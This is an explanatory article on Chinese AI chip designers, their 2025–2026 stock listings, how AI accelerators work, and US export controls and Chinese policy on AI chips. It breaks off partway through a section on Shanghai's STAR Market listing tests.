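# Chinese AI chipmakers on the stock market and China's drive for chip self-sufficiency

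## What do Chinese AI chipmakers do, and who are they?

Chinese AI chipmakers design processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, mainly for data centres in China. Nvidia, an American company, is the world's leading supplier of these processors. US export controls limit what it may sell in China, and the Chinese government wants domestic chips to replace Nvidia's. Six of the Chinese companies first sold shares to the public between December 2025 and November 2026: Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, Iluvatar CoreX, Enflame and Denglin. Cambricon and Hygon had listed years earlier. The internet companies Baidu and Alibaba have applied to list their chip units, Kunlunxin and T-Head. Huawei, the telecommunications company that designs the Ascend chips, is not listed.

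### What an AI chip does

An AI model consists largely of numbers, its weights, arranged in layers. A text or an image enters the model as a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights and adds up the products. If a layer receives *n* numbers, each of its outputs is a sum of the form

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the *x*'s are the incoming numbers and the *w*'s are weights. A layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs therefore needs 64 million multiplications, and about as many additions, for one pass. No output in the layer depends on another, so a machine can calculate them all at once. The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer has at most a few hundred powerful cores, which suit long chains of varied instructions. An AI chip, or accelerator, gives much of its area to thousands of simple units that multiply and add side by side.

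Developers use these chips for two jobs. The first is training, in which the chip runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. This takes roughly six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Large models learn from trillions of tokens, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips, which must exchange results at every step. The links between chips therefore matter nearly as much as the chips themselves, and one faulty chip can hold up all the others.

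Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The weights stay fixed, and the arithmetic falls to about two operations per weight for each token. But a language model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every token. With 70 billion weights of one byte each, that is 70 gigabytes per token, although an operator can process many users' requests together so that each read serves all of them. Memory speed often limits inference before arithmetic speed does. Inference also needs fewer chips working in step, which makes it the easier of the two markets for a newcomer to enter.

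Some companies design separate products for training and inference. Iluvatar CoreX's *Annual Report 2025* describes a TG series for training, with an architecture for linking many chips into clusters, and a ZK series for inference, with stronger units for whole-number arithmetic. Whole numbers take less space and energy than decimals, and a trained model usually still works well enough with the lower precision.

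### General-purpose and specialised chips

The most common AI chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, which involves calculating the colour of millions of points independently. The same parallel hardware turned out to suit neural networks. A general-purpose GPU (GPGPU) can run almost any calculation that can be split into pieces and run in parallel. Iluvatar CoreX, for example, has adapted scientific software for molecular dynamics and weather forecasting to its chips.

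A specialised AI chip handles a narrower range of work than a general-purpose GPU. Its designers build the circuits around the few operations that dominate AI models, above all the multiplication of large grids of numbers. Google's TPU, Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's chips are all of this type. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, explained the trade-off in 证券时报's *国产AI芯片四小龙齐聚资本市场 行业进入系统性竞争新阶段* (2026). Specialised chips do more computing per unit of area and energy, which suits large-scale inference. But each maker has its own software tools, which support some operations poorly, and moving a model onto the chip takes a more skilled team. General-purpose GPUs suit customers who change their algorithms often or run many kinds of work on one cluster.

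Wang expects the two designs to coexist. Goldman Sachs, cited in the same article, forecasts that chips other than general-purpose GPUs will grow from 36% of the AI chips shipped in AI servers in 2024 to 45% in 2027. Business reporters often call any AI chip a "GPU", so the label alone doesn't reliably show which kind of chip a company designs.

### From design to server

Nearly all the companies in this market are fabless, meaning they design chips and pay another company to manufacture them. The word comes from "fab", short for fabrication plant.

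Engineers start designing a chip by choosing its architecture, which includes how many arithmetic units it will have, which number formats it will handle and how it will connect to memory and other chips. They describe the circuits in a specialised programming language, usually license some ready-made blocks from other firms, and simulate the whole design to look for faults. Software then turns the description into a physical layout of billions of transistors. The engineers send this layout to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out, and an error found afterwards can delay the chip by months.

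The manufacturer is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest, and SMIC in Shanghai is the most advanced in mainland China. A foundry projects the layout onto silicon discs called wafers and builds up the circuits layer by layer over several months. It then tests the wafer and cuts it into individual chips. Some chips have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. Yield tends to be lower for large chips, including most AI accelerators.

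The processor also needs memory, which other manufacturers make. Most high-performance accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and joined by vertical connections. The stacks sit beside the processor and feed it data far faster than ordinary memory could. According to *GPGPU企业登临科技登陆港交所* (杨, 2026), Denglin instead chose LPDDR, the low-power memory used in mobile phones, and relies on its chip's internal layout to make up for the slower supply of data. The result is a cheaper product for companies that run AI on their own premises.

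Next, a foundry or specialist packaging firm mounts the processor and memory on a base with very fine wiring, then seals and tests the package. Denglin's packaging partner is Tongfu Microelectronics, a Chinese company. The package goes onto a circuit board to make an accelerator card or module. A server maker typically fits eight of these into one machine alongside CPUs, and a data-centre operator links the servers into a cluster. Chip designers are often involved in these later stages too. Iluvatar CoreX, for example, sells complete servers and clusters, together with the software that distributes work among the chips. Enflame, Moore Threads and their competitors are also developing "supernodes", groups of accelerators with links so fast that software can treat them almost as a single machine.

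A fabless company designs the chip's architecture and circuits, checks the design and writes the software itself. It buys fabrication, memory and usually packaging, so its suppliers' output limits how many chips it can sell, however good the design. Development also takes years. Alibaba's engineers began work on their main AI accelerator around 2020 and finished developing and testing it in late 2022 or early 2023, according to Cheng in *Alibaba clears public listing plan for chip unit T-Head*.

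### Why it is costly to leave CUDA

A chip is of little use without a compiler, the software that translates a developer's program into instructions the chip can run. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, came out in 2007 and includes a compiler, a programming language and libraries of ready-made routines that Nvidia's engineers have tuned over many years. Developers wrote most AI software for CUDA first.

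Many AI developers work entirely in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls CUDA routines for them. Another maker's chip needs an equivalent of each of those routines, or operators, and somebody has to write any that are missing and tune any that run slowly. The customer then has to check that the model still gives the same results, retrain staff and, if it keeps its Nvidia machines, maintain two versions of the software. Zhang Xinyuan, head of research at the consultancy Kefangde, told 证券时报 that the habits, engineering standards and trust built up over more than a decade of CUDA are hard for Chinese suppliers to overcome.

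Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren make platforms that accept programs written in the style of Nvidia's CUDA, so developers can carry over much of their existing code. Moore Threads calls its platform MUSA and counts more than 800,000 developers of various kinds in its ecosystem. Iluvatar CoreX has also released a platform compatible with the common ways of programming GPUs. Compatible code still needs testing and tuning, since a routine that suits Nvidia's circuits may run poorly on another chip.

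Enflame's platform, TopsRider, does not support CUDA. The company's chairman, Zhao Lidong, argues that inference depends less and less on CUDA and that customers increasingly choose on value for money. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument has some merit. An operator that serves one model to millions of users can pay to convert its CUDA code once and spread the cost across them. A research team that tries a new design every week would have to pay for a conversion each time.

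### The companies

Several of the start-ups have founders from American chip companies. Zhang Jianzhong founded Moore Threads in 2020 (Cao, 2026, *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges*). He had previously worked at Nvidia (Dina, 2026, *Moore Threads plans a Hong Kong listing after its shares surged 420%*), where he ran its business in China. Moore Threads makes what it calls full-function GPUs, which handle graphics as well as AI. Chen Weiliang, Peng Li and Yang Jian founded MetaX, also in 2020. All three came from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs. MetaX designs general-purpose GPUs for training and inference.

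Enflame's founders, Zhao Lidong and Zhang Yalin, had also worked at AMD, but the company they started in 2018 chose specialised chips for cloud data centres. Its backers include the internet company Tencent (Peddie, 2026, *Enflame completes China's four-dragons IPOs*), which is also its main customer. Four engineers from Vivante, a firm that licensed GPU designs for use in other companies' chips, founded the smaller Denglin in November 2017. Denglin makes general-purpose GPUs, which it sold at first to "smart city" projects and now sells for private company clouds.

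The founders of Biren and Iluvatar CoreX came from outside the GPU business. Zhang Wen, a former president of the facial-recognition company SenseTime, started Biren in 2019 and recruited experienced GPU designers to build general-purpose chips. Li Yunpeng, who had worked at the software company Oracle, founded Iluvatar CoreX in 2015, and Gai Lujiang now leads it. Chinese media call Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Enflame the "four little dragons" of AI chips. The label leaves out Iluvatar CoreX, even though it listed eight months before Enflame.

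Cambricon and Hygon have roots in Chinese state research. Chen Tianshi founded Cambricon in 2016 to commercialise specialised AI processors that he and his brother, Chen Yunji, had developed at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Hygon was founded in 2014, and its largest shareholder is Sugon, a supercomputer maker that grew out of the same academy. Hygon built its first server CPUs on technology licensed from AMD, and also sells general-purpose accelerators under the name DCU.

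The remaining suppliers began inside much larger companies. The former army engineer Ren Zhengfei founded Huawei in 1987. Huawei designs chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon and introduced the specialised Ascend line in 2018. Kunlunxin began as an internal chip team at the search company Baidu in 2012, according to *消息称百度旗下昆仑芯瞄准 500 亿美元估值，计划赴港 IPO* (杨, 2026). It later became a separate company under Baidu's control and makes specialised AI chips.

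Alibaba formed T-Head in 2018 by combining the chip team of its research institute, DAMO Academy, with C-Sky, a chip designer it had acquired (陈, 2026, *拟分拆平头哥独立上市，阿里巴巴在下什么棋？*). Its first chip, in 2019, was a specialised inference processor. T-Head later developed a more general accelerator, the PPU, which it now sells under the name Zhenwu. T-Head's path from design to use was shorter because its engineers could study the workloads of Alibaba's own cloud business, while independent designers usually spend months or years collecting requirements from many customers.

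These corporate chip businesses are larger suppliers than the start-ups. Among Chinese companies, Huawei shipped the most AI accelerators in China in 2025, followed by T-Head, with Kunlunxin and Cambricon tied for third, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in 证券时报. The companies in the recent wave of listings are therefore not the biggest part of China's supply.

### What it means to list

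A share is part of the ownership of a company. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time, and from then on anyone with access to the stock exchange can trade them. The company receives the money from the new shares it sells. It receives nothing directly when investors later trade shares with each other, though a high share price helps it raise more money. To raise money from the public, the company has to publish audited accounts and disclose its main risks.

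The companies have used Shanghai's STAR Market, which is for technology companies, and the Hong Kong exchange. The table gives their positions in early December 2026. "Wave" means the run of listings that began in December 2025.

| Company | Founded | Main type of AI chip | Position on the stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | 2020 | General-purpose GPU | Wave: Shanghai, December 2025 |
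| MetaX | 2020 | General-purpose GPU | Wave: Shanghai, December 2025 |
| Biren | 2019 | General-purpose GPU | Wave: Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 2015 | General-purpose GPU | Wave: Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| Enflame | 2018 | Specialised | Wave: Shanghai, September 2026 |
| Denglin | 2017 | General-purpose GPU | Wave: Hong Kong, November 2026 |
| Cambricon | 2016 | Specialised | Earlier: Shanghai, 2020 |
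| Hygon | 2014 | General-purpose accelerator | Earlier: Shanghai, 2022 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 2012 | Specialised | Applied: Hong Kong |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 2018 | General-purpose accelerator | Applied: Hong Kong |
| Ascend (Huawei) | 2018, first chips | Specialised | Private |

Kunlunxin and T-Head both filed confidentially, which lets a company begin the exchange's review before it publishes its accounts. Kunlunxin filed in Hong Kong on 1 January 2026. In May, according to DoNews' *昆仑芯*, it also began the formal preparation that mainland rules require before a STAR Market application. T-Head filed on 11 September. Each listing would be a spin-off, in which a parent company lists a subsidiary separately. Alibaba will keep T-Head as a subsidiary, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong* (2026).

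Companies listed in Shanghai can also sell H shares, which are shares of mainland companies that trade in Hong Kong. Moore Threads and MetaX have both announced plans to do this. In July, *Chinese GPU start-up MetaX confidentially files for Hong Kong listing* (Chan, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that MetaX had already filed and aimed to list by the end of the year.

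## Why does China want its own AI chips?

China wants its own AI chips because the best foreign ones come from Nvidia, an American company, and the US government has repeatedly changed what Nvidia may sell in China. The policy predates those restrictions, as the Chinese government set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before Washington limited AI chip sales to the whole country. Since 2025 Beijing has also held back some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, so a Chinese company now usually needs approval from both governments to buy Nvidia's better chips.

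### The first US limits, October 2022

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, keeps a list of goods that nobody may send to certain countries without a licence. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put advanced AI chips on that list for all buyers in China, civilian or military. BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and other weapons, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its citizens.

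A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits at once. One concerned arithmetic:

bits per operation × trillions of operations per second ≥ 4,800

A chip scores 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The other limit was 600 gigabytes a second for data passing between the chip and other chips, excluding memory. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS reviews most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses them unless the applicant can show a good reason for an exception.

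The controls on chipmaking equipment took effect on 7 October 2022. On 12 October, BIS restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and the limits on chips themselves followed on 21 October. BIS also claimed authority, under its foreign direct product rules, over chips that foreign factories make with certain American technology or tools. TSMC in Taiwan uses such tools, so a Chinese company couldn't escape the limits by designing an equally powerful chip and having TSMC make it.

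Within weeks, Nvidia slowed the A100's links to 400 gigabytes a second without reducing its arithmetic performance, and sold the result in China as the A800. It later made similar changes to the H100, a newer chip that scores about 15,800, to produce the H800. Both versions were legal because a chip needed a licence only if it reached both the arithmetic and link-speed limits. The H800's arithmetic score was more than three times the limit, but its links were below the speed limit.

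### The 2023 revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the October 2022 rule, effective 17 November 2023. The legal publisher Mondaq noted that BIS dropped the test for the speed of a chip's links, so a fast processor now needed a licence even if its links were slow.

The limit on the arithmetic score, now called total processing performance, stayed at 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security added a second measure, performance density, which is roughly the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could have split one large processor into several small chips, each below 4,800, and joined them in a single package. Bureau officials described the new measure as a way to "preempt future workarounds".

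A chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. BIS also created a band just below these thresholds. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, the band covered chips that scored from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters of these chips could notify BIS, which had 25 days to let the sale proceed or require a licence.

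The new limits covered the A800 and H800 as well as the A100 and H100. Digitimes reported that they also covered the L40, the L40S and even the RTX 4090, a video game card. Nvidia responded with the H20, designed around the new limits. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 2,368. Its processor has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. Both figures are just outside the restricted range. Nvidia also gave the H20 more memory than the H100 and a faster memory connection, since BIS had set no limit on either. That made it a much better inference chip than its arithmetic score suggests.

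### The Entity Listings

On 17 October 2023, the day it announced the revised limits, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also added companies to its Entity List, which names organisations that the US government considers a risk to its national security or foreign policy. *Entity List Additions* (2023) named 13 companies, including Moore Threads, Biren and their subsidiaries. Moore Threads and Biren have since gone public.

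The performance limits apply only to powerful chips, but an Entity Listing restricts sales to a company however powerful the product is. Suppliers need a licence to send Moore Threads or Biren anything subject to US export rules, including ordinary components and design software, and BIS refuses by default. BIS also gave both companies a designation that extends the licence requirement to many foreign-made goods. A foundry that uses American tools therefore risks breaking US law if it makes even a low-performance chip for them.

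BIS listed the companies for what their chips could do, arguing that advanced processors can provide AI for weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance. Its notice doesn't describe any sale by either company to the Chinese military. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company to the list by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

BIS had already added several of their competitors to the list: Huawei in May 2019, Hygon in June 2019 and Cambricon in December 2022. A listing restricts trade in goods, software and technology with a company, but it doesn't in itself stop anyone from buying the company's shares.

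Some American lawmakers have criticised the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over the administration's refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to the list, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

### Memory, December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), requiring a licence to send it to China. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and companies had until 31 December to comply with most of it, according to the bureau's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024).

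BIS set the limit low enough to cover all the HBM then in production. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, made most of it, so a control on American goods alone would have had little effect. BIS extended the control to foreign-made HBM through another direct product rule, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. BIS also created an exception for some sales to American and allied companies operating in China.

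The control covered HBM sold separately. If a manufacturer had already packaged the HBM with a processor, BIS judged the whole package by the processor's score. As a result, in early 2025 a Chinese company could still buy HBM attached to Nvidia's H20, but a Chinese chip designer could no longer buy the same memory for its own processor.

### The reversals over the H20 and H200

On 9 April 2025 US officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with similar memory or link speeds, according to the company's disclosure six days later. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences. In August President Donald Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese buyers had thus lost and regained their main legal source of Nvidia chips within about four months.

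After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025, Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced generation. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and the same arithmetic score, which is more than six times the H20's.

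BIS published the change as a rule in January 2026. The H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips still need a licence, but BIS now considers each application on its merits, subject to security and supply conditions. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China so that the US government could collect a 25% import tariff. The government probably used an import tariff because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

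Washington approved sales of Nvidia AI chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them to China in the quarter ending 25 October.

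Kress was standing in for Jensen Huang, who had resigned the week before and returned to the post later in November. Huang had faced questions about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a company that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. The affair made Congress more eager to tighten the rules.

### Chips in other countries' data centres

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, for example by renting computing time over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. The controls on shipments to China did not stop this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), an announcement dated 15 November, a new rule is intended to prevent companies from using such arrangements to get round the existing restrictions.

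The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out its main provisions. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China. The same applies to Macau and to other countries under a US arms embargo.

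"Significant" means a combined score above 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit, or 95 servers with eight chips each. That is enough to run a large model for many users but far too few to train a leading one quickly. BIS adds together the scores of data centres that work as a single system, so an operator can't stay below the limit by spreading the chips over several sites. The rule also covers chips a data centre already owns and later transfers to this use.

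Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of smuggling, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

The rule also affects Chinese chip designers directly. BIS already required foundries and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted AI processors unless they could show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when BIS has not approved the chip's designer, depending on where the designer or its parent is based.

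### The proposals before Congress

BIS can change its own rules quickly, as it did with the H200. Several members of Congress want limits that a president could not lift so easily. In July 2026, legislators moved to add three measures on chips to the annual defence bill. The Chinese government called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

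On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it also addresses Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.
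- Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to make companies track where exported AI chips are or keep checks on their stocks of them.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale of chipmaking machines to China by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and make them seek American permission to service restricted machines there. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

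None of these proposals was law in early December. The AI Overwatch Act would keep the H200 under case-by-case licensing but let Congress stop individual sales. Scott himself went further at a hearing with Huang on the same day, saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Chinese officials and executives have to allow for the possibility that Washington will end any supply it currently permits.

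### What the Chinese government has published

The Chinese government began trying to build a chip industry long before these controls. In 2014 it published national guidelines for the industry and created the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. The fund buys stakes in chip companies and gets most of its money from the finance ministry, state banks and other state-owned companies. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase and 204 billion in a second phase that began in 2019. A third phase, established in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), is larger than the first two combined. Much of the money has gone to factories, equipment and materials, which fabless AI chip companies depend on but do not own.

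In 2020 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued tax breaks for chip designers that the government classes as important. These companies pay no corporate income tax for five years, starting with their first profitable year, and 10% after that. A company still making losses gets no immediate benefit.

The government based its current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, on recommendations that the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted in October 2025. The recommendations call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in several technologies, and they list integrated circuits first. A five-year plan sets priorities for ministries, local governments and state banks, but doesn't itself require private companies to buy Chinese chips.

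Some local governments have gone further. In April 2024, the city of Beijing published a plan offering subsidies to companies that buy domestic GPUs to provide AI computing services. The city aimed for its AI computing centres to run entirely on domestic hardware and software by 2027.

The central government has also challenged Nvidia openly. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the H20's return, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contain "back doors" for remote access. In September, the market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law over its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Neither step banned a product, but both gave Chinese companies a reason to hesitate before placing large orders.

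### What is known only from unnamed sources

The measures that most directly affect purchases are harder to document. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China. The following month the newspaper reported that customs officers had stepped up checks on Nvidia chips at major ports.

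In November 2025 Reuters reported guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on projects further along case by case. That month, the *Financial Times* reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, provinces with many data centres, were cutting electricity bills by up to half for operators that used domestic chips. Chinese chips generally use more electricity for the same work, so the discount offsets one of their disadvantages.

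All these reports cite people familiar with the matter. They come from news organisations with a good record on the subject and are consistent with one another, but outsiders can't check the wording of the instructions or who received them. Officials can also relax guidance quietly more easily when it is unpublished, for example if domestic chips run short.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 follows the same pattern. In January 2026, soon after Washington opened the way for sales, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip was not allowed. The government later let in limited numbers. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the preceding months, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne carried in November. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

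The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either the estimate is too high, or Nvidia sold most of the chips in other quarters or has not yet counted them as sales. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips that reached it with a valid licence already count as exported to China, and the main remaining obstacle appears to come from Beijing.

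### Which Nvidia chips may a Chinese company buy?

The table gives the position in early December 2026 for a company in mainland China. The Chinese column relies mostly on press reports.

| Nvidia chip | US rules | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell data-centre chips, such as the B200 | Licence needed, presumption of denial | No legal supply to approve |
| H200 | Licence needed, decided case by case; ten companies approved | Small imports allowed, large ones held back |
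| H20 | Licence needed since April 2025 | Regulator raised security concerns in July 2025 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Designed to stay within the US limits | Large technology companies told not to buy it |

The H200 is therefore the strongest Nvidia AI chip that a Chinese company can lawfully import, and it needs approval from both governments to do so. Even with approval, the company may not be able to get one, because Nvidia has stopped shipping them. Data centres with state funding are more restricted than private ones and reportedly cannot install any foreign AI chips in new projects.

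Some companies obtain chips illegally. Huang acknowledged at the December hearing that smugglers take computers containing Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal reported. These chips add to China's computing power without appearing in either country's official trade figures.

### Have US controls helped Chinese chipmakers?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has defended licensed chip sales to China as a way to keep American influence there, and warned that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

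He is describing an effect that a tariff or import ban can also have, though in this case the foreign government imposed the barrier. A new chipmaker struggles to win customers from Nvidia because its chips are slower and switching from CUDA is expensive. If customers can't buy from Nvidia, they have to pay to switch. Their orders then fund the next chip, and their engineers find and fix faults in the software, which makes the chip more attractive to the next customer. Growing sales also attract more investment.

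Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, opposes selling either powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Supporters of the export controls generally argue that the Chinese government would have built up its own suppliers anyway, and that the controls leave those suppliers with fewer and weaker chips to sell. Huang and Amodei both have a commercial interest, since Huang wants to sell chips to Chinese companies and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers that would use them.

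The timing supports part of the reply to Huang. The Big Fund began in 2014, and the companies described in the first section all existed before October 2022. But the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE for several months in 2018 and placed Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX all started in 2019 or 2020. China wanted its own chips before any of these measures, but American pressure may well have made investors and engineers take the opportunity more seriously.

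The H200 also counts against the simplest version of Huang's argument. In 2026 the US allowed China to buy this chip, which is far better than the H20. The Chinese government limited imports to protect the domestic market, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Huang could answer that it was able to do so only because three years of US export controls had given domestic suppliers customers and experience. The order of events is consistent with both explanations.

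Washington introduced two kinds of control together. Restrictions on finished AI chips increase demand for Chinese alternatives, while restrictions on HBM, chipmaking machines and the use of foreign foundries reduce the number and quality of chips that Chinese companies can produce. Huang's argument is about finished chips, and the claim that controls keep Chinese chips scarce rests mainly on the restrictions on inputs. Both can be true, in which case Chinese chipmakers have gained a captive market that they cannot fully supply.

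Sales data could show which effect is stronger. If Chinese chipmakers have unsold stock and their orders rise when Nvidia leaves the market, the restrictions on finished chips are bringing them business. If they have long waiting lists and sell everything they can make, extra demand mostly raises their prices, and the limits on manufacturing and memory determine how many chips China gets. Higher prices would still help them in the long run by funding research.

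Researchers could test how the April 2025 ban on the H20 affected demand for Chinese chips by comparing Chinese chipmakers' new orders before, during and after it. The ban suits such a test because it came suddenly and Washington reversed it after only about three months. Orders are a better measure than revenue because a chipmaker may deliver months after a customer signs. The comparison becomes harder from the end of July, when the Chinese regulator acted against the H20.

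Ordinary server processors offer another comparison. Washington has placed far fewer limits on their sale to China, while Chinese policy favours domestic suppliers of both kinds of chip. If domestic server processors had gained ground as quickly as domestic AI chips, that would suggest Chinese policy was the main cause. Much faster gains in AI chips would strengthen Huang's case, although the rapid growth in demand for AI would explain some of the difference.

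The clearest evidence would come if Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong to private buyers. If those companies then cancelled orders for domestic chips, it would mean they had been buying domestic chips only because they couldn't get better ones. If they took the H200s and kept their domestic orders, it would mean the shortage of computing power was large enough to create demand for both, and letting Nvidia back in would do little to slow its Chinese competitors.

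## How did loss-making chipmakers get listed, and how did the sales go?

All six Chinese AI chipmakers that went public between December 2025 and November 2026 had made a loss in the year before they listed. The Shanghai and Hong Kong exchanges let technology companies qualify on revenue, research spending or expected market value instead of profit. Together, the six companies raised about US$4 billion, about a third of what Nvidia spent on research in its 2025 financial year. Five of the shares ended their first day above the offer price, and MetaX's closed at almost eight times that price. Denglin, the last to list, closed below its offer price.

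Before listing, the companies relied mainly on private investment, some of it from the state. Enflame's chairman, Zhao Lidong, said AI chip companies found it very hard to raise money in 2023 and 2024, according to Yicai Global's *Enflame's Stock Almost Triples in Value as Tencent-Backed Chipmaker Debuts in Shanghai* (2026). A subsidiary of Shanghai State-Owned Capital Investment backed Enflame within ten days of its founding, and in December 2024 a fund under the same group co-led a further 2.7 billion yuan round with Tencent. Venture investors in China often have a contractual right to their money back if a company fails to list by an agreed date, so a listing can free the company from that obligation as well as raise cash.

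### Shanghai's tests for companies without profits

The Shanghai exchange opened the STAR Market in 2019 with five financial tests, of which an ordinary applicant has to pass only one. One test requires profits. The other four are open to companies making losses:

- an expected market value of at least 1.5 billion yuan, revenue of at least 200 million yuan in the latest year, and research spending equal to at least 15% of revenue over three years
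- a market value of at least 2 billion yuan, revenue of at least 300 million yuan, and at least 100 million yuan in cash from operations over three years
- a market value of at least 3 billion yuan and revenue of at least 300 million yuan
- a market value of at least 4 billion yuan with no minimum revenue, for a company with a promising technology, a large potential market and some early results

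Moore Threads had revenue of 438 million yuan in 2024 and MetaX had 743 million. At their offer prices, both were worth more than 40 billion yuan, so they easily met the revenue and market-value requirements.

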